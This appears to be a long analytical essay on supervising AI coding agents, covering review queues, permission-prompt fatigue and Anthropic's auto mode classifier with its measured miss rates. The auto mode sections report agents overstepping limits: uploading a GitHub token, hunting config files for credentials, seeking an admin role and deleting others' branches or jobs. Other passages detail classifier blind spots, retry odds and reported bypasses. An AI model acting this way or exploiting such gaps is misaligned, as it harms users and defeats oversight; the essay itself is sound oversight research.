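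*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The 16 developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had cut their time by 20%. Screen recordings showed that they spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. The developers did this checking themselves, before anybody else saw the code.

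That slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both intervals included no effect. METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because between 30% and 50% of the developers had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. Some also found it hard to report their time because they worked on something else while an agent ran. Developers can do other work while they wait for an agent or a reviewer, but not while they are reading code.

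Waiting can grow enormously while reading time stays the same. In the simplest model of a queue, with pull requests arriving at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per day and a reviewer who can handle $\mu$ per day on average, the average time from arrival to finished review is

$$\frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}.$$

A reviewer who can handle ten pull requests a day and receives five will finish each one, on average, a fifth of a working day after it arrives. If nine arrive per day, the average rises to a full day. The delay is five times as long, even though the load has less than doubled and the reviewer reads each pull request as carefully as before. Reading twice as fast would raise the review rate $\mu$ to 20 a day and cut the delay to about a tenth of a day, so a long queue creates strong pressure to skim.

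One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said of pull request authors, "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Others reported that the size and number of AI-written pull requests strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. They often found the purpose of an AI-written change unclear, and they had trouble judging how deeply to review when they did not know how the author had used AI. More reviewers would shorten the queue but would not explain why a change is needed. The author has to understand the change and give that explanation, ideally in a pull request short enough to read properly.

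Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by the same person, and showing reviewers their approval rates alongside the defects found later. These measures address carelessness but don't shorten the review queue. Rotation might lengthen it if the new reviewer has to learn the code first.

Automated review, by contrast, is fast, but its speed doesn't show that it is good. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a median wait of one to five minutes for a first review by an AI. Meta automated the review of changes it rated as low-risk, and *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) reports that their median review time was 35% lower than for changes that humans reviewed. Low-risk changes would probably have gone through faster anyway, so the true saving may be smaller. Still, removing four of the nine daily pull requests from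 the hypothetical queue would bring the delay back to a fifth of a day without any skimming. Safety would then depend on the risk rating, because a dangerous change that the system rates as harmless never reaches a human.

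## Permission prompts and what users do with them

With a risk rating like Meta's, software decides which changes no human sees. For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, instead asked its user to approve each action by default. Unlike a review afterwards, asking first lets the user stop a command before it does damage, but it also produces many questions. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced this default with an automated check for subscribers to several of its plans and published the data behind the change.

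According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. As of June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

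An allow-rule can be much broader than it looks. For example, a rule for any command that begins with "python" lets an agent delete files, send data to a stranger or start any other command, because a Python program can do all of these. Anthropic says that 43% have rules of this kind and that another 5% allow every shell command. The wording suggests, but doesn't confirm, that these are shares of all active users. If they are, nearly everybody who wrote a rule wrote one that lets an agent run anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

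### Reading an approval rate

A 97% approval rate is compatible with careful review. If one command in a thousand is harmful, as in the customer database example, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, more than Claude Code's users do. Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people approve by reflex.

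A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same approval rate, as with pull requests. If 10,000 prompts include ten harmful commands, a user who refuses those ten and 290 harmless ones ($d = 1$) has the same 97% approval rate as a user who approves all ten and refuses 300 harmless ones ($d = 0$).

The 39% rejection rate for plans is also hard to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that users scrutinise plans more than commands, but plans also include choices about what to build, so a user can reject a safe plan because they would prefer something else. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) classified the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. The figures are rough because a language model did the classifying,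 but the difference is large. Users who have left the choice of commands to the agent have little reason to refuse one unless it looks dangerous.

### A planted command

Measuring $d$ requires knowing which commands were dangerous, so Anthropic planted dangerous ones. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

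The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic's auto mode, in which a classifier judges each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of the table follows from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
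| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row suggests that having a human review the commands the automated check allows would add very little. Testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, whereas about 16 would be expected if testers and auto mode made their mistakes independently. The commands that got past auto mode seem to have been harder for people too. Adding the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

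Testers also did worse later in their sessions, as approval fatigue would predict. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to recognise. Part of the decline could still come from differences between testers, because those who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic does not report the comparison needed to rule this out, between early and late commands among testers whose sessions were equally long.

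Even the early 17% is below the 20% at which asking broke even in the database example. At 5%, a question that costs 2 dollars prevents 50 cents of expected loss.

The experiment probably made the testers look worse than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and the agent could not destroy anything they cared about. Approving freely in a disposable environment is also fairly sensible. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment.

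Other features probably made the testers look better. They knew they were being evaluated, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. In 31 of the incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, by contrast, the prompt didn't reveal what the command would do. Working developers could therefore catch more or less than 13.6% of dangerous commands. But even if they caught three times that share, they would catch 41%, less than half of auto mode's rate.

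Anthropic also sells auto mode, and an agent that stops less often is a more attractive product. Its post doesn't list the planted commands or report how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this experiment. The refusal rate matters because a check that blocks everything catches 100% of dangerous commands. The result is good evidence that people miss most of the dangerous commands in a stream of harmless ones, but weaker evidence that auto mode is a good replacement.

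Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. However, users were not randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged in each mode.

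The experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also casts doubt on human approval. Participants supervised an agent through one simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. In one group, every action needed the participant's approval. A second group answered only the requests that a model escalated to them, and a third wrote four standing rules before the day began. The model escalated all seven overreaching actions, so in the second group those actions could run only if a participant approved them.

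Salerno and colleagues report that humans explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions, and that the standing rules blocked fewer of them than either of the other arrangements did. Participants who wrote rules mostly chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running. Some of the approvals may have been deliberate, since a user can welcome an action they didn't request.

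### What developers say they do

Developers describe their own habits more favourably. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are probably not precise, since 70% reported elsewhere in the survey that they pay close attention to permissions. One of the study's 18 interviewees complained that reviewing requests defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

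About 77% of respondents said that they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said the same of unexpected requests. Checking selectively would save effort for dangerous requests, but only if reviewers recognise the danger before deciding how closely to read, and somebody who skims may not notice it.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to review its permission prompts more carefully than others do. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, from reading secret files to running destructive commands. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, developers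 who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed, were less likely to approve four of the riskier types without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, while answering a prompt requires them to predict an action's effect.

Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap persisted after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Heavy users probably both hear about more problems and face more prompts, and the adjustment may not capture all of that, so the gap does not show that hearing about problems makes people careless.

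These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues discarded about two-thirds of their 583 submissions, many because the respondent had finished implausibly fast. They treat approving actions without close review as a habit rather than a mistake, because it can be reasonable when the action is familiar and low-risk.

The survey suggests that users do not reliably match autonomy to risk. Wu and colleagues asked how much independence developers gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, including testing, planning and security. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. Developers who granted more independence also tended to check prompts less closely.

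Some forms of adaptive autonomy use a person's past approvals to decide which actions no longer need permission. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. Suppose a system stops asking about a type of command after twenty approvals in a row. It will stop asking even a user who read none of the twenty prompts and so never judged the command safe.

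### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who stop answering prompts don't necessarily stop supervising. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) appeared in February, while Claude Code still asked about each action by default. It found that users with fewer than 50 sessions behind them ran the agent with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with about ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

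Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (being in the loop) to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong (being on the loop). The data fit this, but other explanations are possible. Manual approval was the default, so some of the rise may just be people configuring the product to their taste. The figures also cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication must have averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have been unusual from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

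Interrupting an agent also protects against a different kind of mistake than permission prompts do. The most common reason for an interruption was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and only 34% when it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A user who is watching can stop an agent that has spent ten minutes on the wrong file, but can't interrupt a deletion that takes a fraction of a second. A user who gives up prompts therefore needs a snapshot or an automatic block for commands like that.

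The agent can also stop on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and less often to clarify a vague request (13%) or get approval before an action (11%). Anthropic takes this as some evidence that the model asks questions when it is uncertain, but cautions that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

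Anthropic concludes from these findings that regulators should not require human approval of every action, and should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene. The results with planted commands support the first recommendation but not the second, because they show that prompts catch few dangerous commands, not that monitoring catches more. Anthropic measured how often users interrupt, but not how often users who are monitoring an agent stop a dangerous action in time.

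### Letting users edit the plan

Since users object to plans far more often than to commands, a designer might ask them to review the plan instead. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 crowdworkers and an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each of six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill or booking a flight, then carried it out in a simulation. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some neither. They earned a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

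The table shows the share of correct results for all six tasks combined and for the three tasks where human involvement made the clearest difference.

| Task | No involvement | Editing the plan | Checking each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan (sound plan, faulty execution) | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Alarm setting (sound plan) | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
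| All six tasks | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The differences in the bottom row are not statistically significant, and they combine effects that went in opposite directions. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it left one transaction out. Users could fix this by editing the plan, but checking the actions never fixed it. In the travel task, the plan was sound but the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request, so checking the actions helped. The alarm plan was already correct, and people who edited it often made it worse.

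He and colleagues also asked participants whether they trusted each plan, and scored an answer as correct if the participant trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 50%, the same as someone would get by trusting all six original plans, three of which were sound. Among participants who could not edit the plans, between 3% and 21% distrusted a flawed one, depending on the task and the group. Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, which falls within that range, although He and colleagues had no product at stake. The comparison is loose because the flaws in the plans were technical and harder to see than a clearly dangerous command.

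Being able to edit did not improve this score, and taking part in both stages increased people's mental load. He et al. conclude that designers should adapt human involvement to the task and the user instead of setting it in advance. Their results support this, since involvement helped where the agent was wrong and sometimes hurt where it was right. But it is difficult to do, because the designer would need some way of telling these cases apart before deciding whether to ask the user.

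### Oversight that wears out the overseer

Mitchell and Ghosh, who had earlier criticized full autonomy, argue with Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their paper draws on existing research and reports no new experiment.

The argument is that an agent produces more plans, tool requests and explanations than a user can follow. Users therefore fall back on quick judgements, such as accepting an explanation because it reads well. Since the agent does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of its current state, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. They become worse at spotting mistakes, which makes quick approval even more likely. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers use these approvals to train later models, training will reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries and plans that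 are easy to skim. The next model's output will then be harder to review properly.

Some of these steps have much better evidence than others. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's data is direct evidence that scrutiny declines within a session, subject to the doubts about who reached the fiftieth prompt. For the loss of skill over months or years, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on evidence from other uses of automation and AI, such as initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. This doesn't show that a programmer who has supervised agents for a year catches fewer dangerous commands than before. They also cite interviews in which developers described feeling distant from the code they had to review, which are more relevant but don't measure the developers' skill.

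The paper presents as a hypothesis the training loop in which careless approvals lead to a model that encourages more of them. There is evidence for part of the loop, since users tend to prefer models that flatter them, but not for all of it.

If skill does fade, the loss probably matters. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, users who seemed to be novices at the task reached a verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or better. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more often, which doesn't look like steady decline. Their skill could still be fading, though, because people may interrupt more often and still miss the actions that matter.

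Fatigue and loss of skill also need different remedies, because a break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who no longer understands the system. For fatigue, Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation and shorter shifts. They also recommend having the agent ask less often, by automating checks that need no judgement and grouping related actions into one review. For loss of skill, they recommend regular work without AI and training in how to evaluate an agent's output. They also want employers to drop output targets that penalise careful review, and to avoid appointing reviewers who benefit from an approval.

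Other remedies deliberately add friction. Users might have to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption their approval rests on. This could help with a handful of important decisions, but doing it for every prompt would make the prompts more burdensome for users who already bypass them in large numbers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI.

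Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers, for instance by checking whether review times shrink while approval rates stay the same. The most informative method is to plant known errors, or "canaries", and see who catches them. Anthropic's swapped prompt was a canary, and an employer could do the same to estimate $d$ among its own staff. It would need many canaries, because a reviewer who catches 3 of 20 planted commands could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. The results would therefore be more informative about a whole team than about one person. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that employers could misuse the data to judge performance.

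The strongest objection they consider is that better tools will solve the problem by showing users clearly what an agent has done and why. They partly agree, but answer that people rarely study explanations closely, and that an explanation can make a wrong action more convincing. Better tools also can't relieve a user's fatigue. But many of the organisational remedies require more than one person. A developer working alone with an agent writes the instructions, answers the prompts and wants the task finished, so nobody else can take a turn reviewing or review without a stake in the result. For that developer, the most practical remedy on the list is to face fewer prompts.

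## Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier in place of the human approver

Developers can turn off permission prompts, but that also removes the check on the agent's actions. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched for Claude Code in March 2026, instead hands approvals to a *guard model*, a separate model that judges an agent's proposed actions before they run. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes it as a middle path between approving every step and skipping permissions altogether, and warns that the guard model will let some risky actions through and block some harmless ones.

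*How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to run migrations on a live database, which would have changed the database's structure. A third hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials. A user told a fourth to "cancel my job", and it tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

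Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager, meaning that the agent understands the goal and tries to help but takes initiative the user would not approve. An agent can also do damage because it makes an honest mistake, follows instructions an attacker planted in something it read, or pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic said in March that it did not currently see the last of these in practice. It tuned the classifier to overeager actions and honest mistakes because it had real examples of both.

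### From "clean up old branches" to a refusal

In another entry in the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". In git, a version-control system, a branch is a separate line of work. Some branches exist only on the user's computer, while remote branches are stored on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them.

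In auto mode, Claude Code would first check this command against a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and against the user's own allow-rules. When auto mode starts, it sets aside the broadest of these rules, including the rule for any command that begins with "python", because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the guard, which Anthropic calls the classifier. Next, it allows any edit to a file inside the project, because the user can review and undo it through version control. Neither step covers deleting remote branches, so the command goes to the classifier.

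The classifier works in two stages. The first is a fast filter that answers yes or no without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass it and run immediately. If it flags an action, the second stage receives the same input with a different final instruction, which asks the model to reason before it decides. Because only that instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

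Anthropic says auto mode would block the branch deletion because the request was vague, the action is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. This example illustrates the design rather than a block Anthropic recorded.

### What the classifier receives

The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Claude Code removes the agent's own prose because the agent could write that the branches it wants to delete are "definitely" its own, or that the user implicitly approved the deletion earlier, and the classifier might accept this. Claude Code also removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning to the agent's input if something looks suspicious.

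Anthropic found that including the prose and the tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. When given only the tool requests, the classifier missed the fewest of these actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. It needs the user's messages because they are the only record of what the user authorised.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check facts the agent looked up. If an agent deletes a job the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a query or made it up. It also can't tell who owns a branch from its name. Anthropic has since added some context back, though still not the agent's prose. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, the classifier also receives the project's file of standing instructions. Claude Code checks for uncommitted changes before running a command that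 would discard them, and passes the result to the classifier.

### Separating permission from purpose

If an agent tries to delete every old remote branch to tidy a repository, the classifier has to decide whether the user's words cover the deletion, not just whether it serves the goal. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

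The classifier first checks an action against more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, weakening security or changing resources that other people share. It then looks for an exception, such as one for installing software that the project already lists, and finally considers the user's intent. In a case inside Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control. Anthropic reports that auto mode caught the mismatch.

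A user can lift many blocks by approving the action in conversation, but the approval has to be specific. "You can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't say which branch's history the agent may overwrite on the server. An approval normally covers one action, but if the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks every push until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the reason for it no longer applies.

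The classifier could have helped in the experiment by Ying and colleagues, where the requirement to wait for a human appeared only in the agent's instructions, because a second model would have enforced it. But the classifier rereads such limits from the conversation at every check, so compaction can erase them for both the classifier and the agent. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which Claude Code enforces whatever the conversation contains.

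The classifier fails most often when judging consent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request) has not agreed to a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no change that did more good than harm.

### Refusals and retries

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. In the branch example, the agent could list the branches and ask which ones to delete. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the agent and asks the user. At launch, Claude Code ended the run if a program was running the agent with no user present to ask, but by November it skipped the blocked action and let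 the agent continue.

Horvitz's scheme had three choices: act, ask or do nothing. Auto mode mostly acts or refuses, and keeps asking in reserve. This suits the reviewer in the database example who caught one harmful command in ten, and whom the agent should never ask. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, had built something closer to Horvitz's scheme. As Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, recounts, his prototype used a small model to approve the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a human. He shelved it when auto mode came out. (Researchers have since trained guards that choose among acting, asking and refusing, which a later section covers.)

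### The error rates that Anthropic published

A check's *false positive rate* is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, and its *false negative rate* is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Anthropic measured these on three sets of actions:

| Set of actions | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Claude Code at Anthropic | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
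| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

On the 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone would have made about 850 wrongful blocks, and the second stage reversed 95% of them, leaving about 40. But it also released some dangerous actions that the filter had caught, which works out to 11% of the correct blocks on the overeager set. That is a good trade if dangerous actions are rare. If dangerous actions make up one in a thousand, about one block in 90 would be justified with the filter alone, compared with one in six with both stages.

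The classifier missed about nine of the 52 overeager actions, or 17%. If those actions were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate would be about 8% to 30%.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed. The set is also unsuitable for comparing the classifier with people, because it includes actions that a person had already caught. The incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected have the opposite bias, because they leave out refused commands.

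In the database example, a check that misses 17% of harmful commands would prevent 8.30 dollars of the 10 dollars of expected loss, without taking any of a human's time. However, letting the agent retry gives the classifier more chances to make a mistake. If it missed each version of a dangerous action 17% of the time, independently, a persistent agent would get one past it within three attempts with probability

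$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 0.43.$$

The attempts would not be independent, because an action that looks dangerous once will probably look dangerous again. In the extreme case where the classifier judges every version alike, the chance stays at 17%.

The number of refusals doesn't show how many were correct. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a software company, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless session of 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrongful block. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he had seen made sense, which is better evidence, but it comes from one person in a customer story that Anthropic published.

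### Attacks and flagged sessions

By August, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings.

The 7% miss rate covers both attacks that Apollo had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had held back. On the held-back attacks, the new version caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If the miss rate on these attacks also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to carry over to attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

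In another commissioned test, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent through planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or any other safeguard, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the classifier. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Rehberger reported later in August that he had bypassed auto mode in most of a small number of attempts.

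The figures from flagged sessions are the hardest to interpret. Serious unrequested harm, meaning harm rated at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic found a lower rate in auto mode at every level of severity.

The gap could come entirely from a difference in how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose that 63 in every 100,000 sessions do serious unrequested harm in both modes, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If, per 100,000 sessions, they flag 1,000 in manual mode and 2,625 in auto mode, harmless ones included, the published percentages follow exactly, even though auto mode prevented no harm. The safety systems might well flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, since an agent that works unattended for hours produces more activity for them to check.

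Some users also chose their mode according to how dangerous the work was. One of the Gusto engineers in Vorwerck's account turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure, so that he can check each action by hand. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities to delete rows from a live database, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Longer auto mode sessions could bias the comparison the other way, because they leave more time for something to go wrong. Randomly assigning users to a mode and grading a random sample of all their sessions would remove both problems.

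### Independent tests

Outside researchers have tested a case almost identical to the branch request. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. They varied how vague each request was, how many targets it covered and how much was at stake. They specified which targets the user had authorised for each request before running Claude Code in auto mode in a simulated environment.

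The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81%. It did poorly on the branch requests, the type Anthropic used to illustrate the design, allowing 17 of 22 unauthorised actions.

Part of the 81% comes from actions the classifier never received. More than a third of the 253 actions were edits to files inside the project, which auto mode allows without review. In these tests, some of those files were the working record of which jobs or stored objects existed, so an agent that couldn't find the usual command edited the record instead. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the tool it had, not trying to evade the check. Being able to undo an edit later is much less reassuring when the file controls something already running.

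The classifier did badly even on the actions it judged, allowing 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 32% of the authorised ones. Ji and colleagues suggest that it reacts to how sweeping a command looks and doesn't check whether each target belongs to the user. It couldn't easily do so, because the list of owners would appear in the tool results that Claude Code removes. When a request involved live systems, the classifier caught more unauthorised actions but also blocked 35% of authorised ones, up from 9%.

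These results are compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and forbidden targets side by side under similar names, which is less common in ordinary work. The agent completed only 30% of the tasks safely without auto mode and 33% with it. A model judged the individual actions, although a person who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 44.

The published miss rates are 5.7% on artificial data leaks, 7% on Apollo's attacks, 11% on the commands planted for paid testers, 17% on overeager actions and 81% on ambiguous requests. The apparent improvement between March and August is not reliable evidence that auto mode got better, because the tests measured different things and the classifier changed between them. Deleting a colleague's branch, for example, is harder to catch than sending passwords to a stranger, because it looks the same as deleting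 one's own branch, whereas sending the passwords looks wrong whatever the user asked for.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied commands whose text doesn't reveal what they do. They built Caper, which runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives a model a short report of the effects, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. They compared it with auto mode on 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Some harm occurred in 62.7% of tasks with auto mode, and in 6.9% when Caper handled approvals in Claude Code.

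They also gave each task a harmless twin with the same request and command. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the twins, and Caper blocked 2.0%. In a version of Caper outside Claude Code, the approving model blocked commands less selectively without the report of effects. Harm rose from 7.8% to 17.6% of tasks, and the share of blocked twins rose from 1.0% to 61.8%.

The size of auto mode's disadvantage is less certain. Wu and colleagues designed the 102 tasks around the weakness that Caper addresses. On 682 broader tasks from another benchmark, the gap was much smaller, at 14.8% for auto mode and 10.0% for Caper. They also replaced the agent and the model behind auto mode's classifier with models from other companies, so they tested auto mode's structure and rules more than Anthropic's product. Caper can restore files but can't recall a message, so it needs to cut off the network while it tries a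 command.

Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, objected at the launch to relying on a model. He preferred a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. Those rules block what they cover every time, whereas a classifier may miss it. Anthropic replies that a sandbox needs configuring for each new capability and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. Users can combine a sandbox with the classifier. In August Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but he pointed to the 11% of planted commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation.

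### From option to default

Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that auto mode began as a research preview on the Team plan, where an administrator had to approve it first. On 7 August Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans a week later. Users who had chosen another default kept it, though some would get a one-time offer to switch. On 22 October Anthropic said that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on those plans the following week.

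By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for sessions with a user present. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook (2026)* lists the exceptions that still start with manual approval, including runs started by another program and organisations with a special configuration for health data.

In March Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise skip permissions. It called the change "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. By August it was comparing auto mode with typical users, who turned out not to be careful. Both judgements can be right, but a default also applies to careful users. They would lose little on clearly dangerous commands, since auto mode blocked nearly all the planted commands that testers refused. They would lose more on a request like "clean up old branches", because the classifier has to infer which branches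 the user meant.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions, and that customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. Auto mode may not have caused the whole increase, because these customers chose to adopt it. Someone also has to review the extra pull requests.

For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves. Some customers have added other exceptions. At the health company Garner, a manager configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, such as emails. At Nuro, an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding turns it off when the agent reviews a colleague's pull request, and reads each review before it goes out.

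## Asking for help when confidence is low

Auto mode checks an agent's actions from outside and rarely interrupts the user. A program can also ask a human for help when the model itself is unsure what to do. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) presents an unusually precise version of this idea for robots that get their plans from a language model. In its system, KnowNo, the user sets how often the robot may fail, and a statistical rule then determines how unsure the model must be before the robot asks for help.

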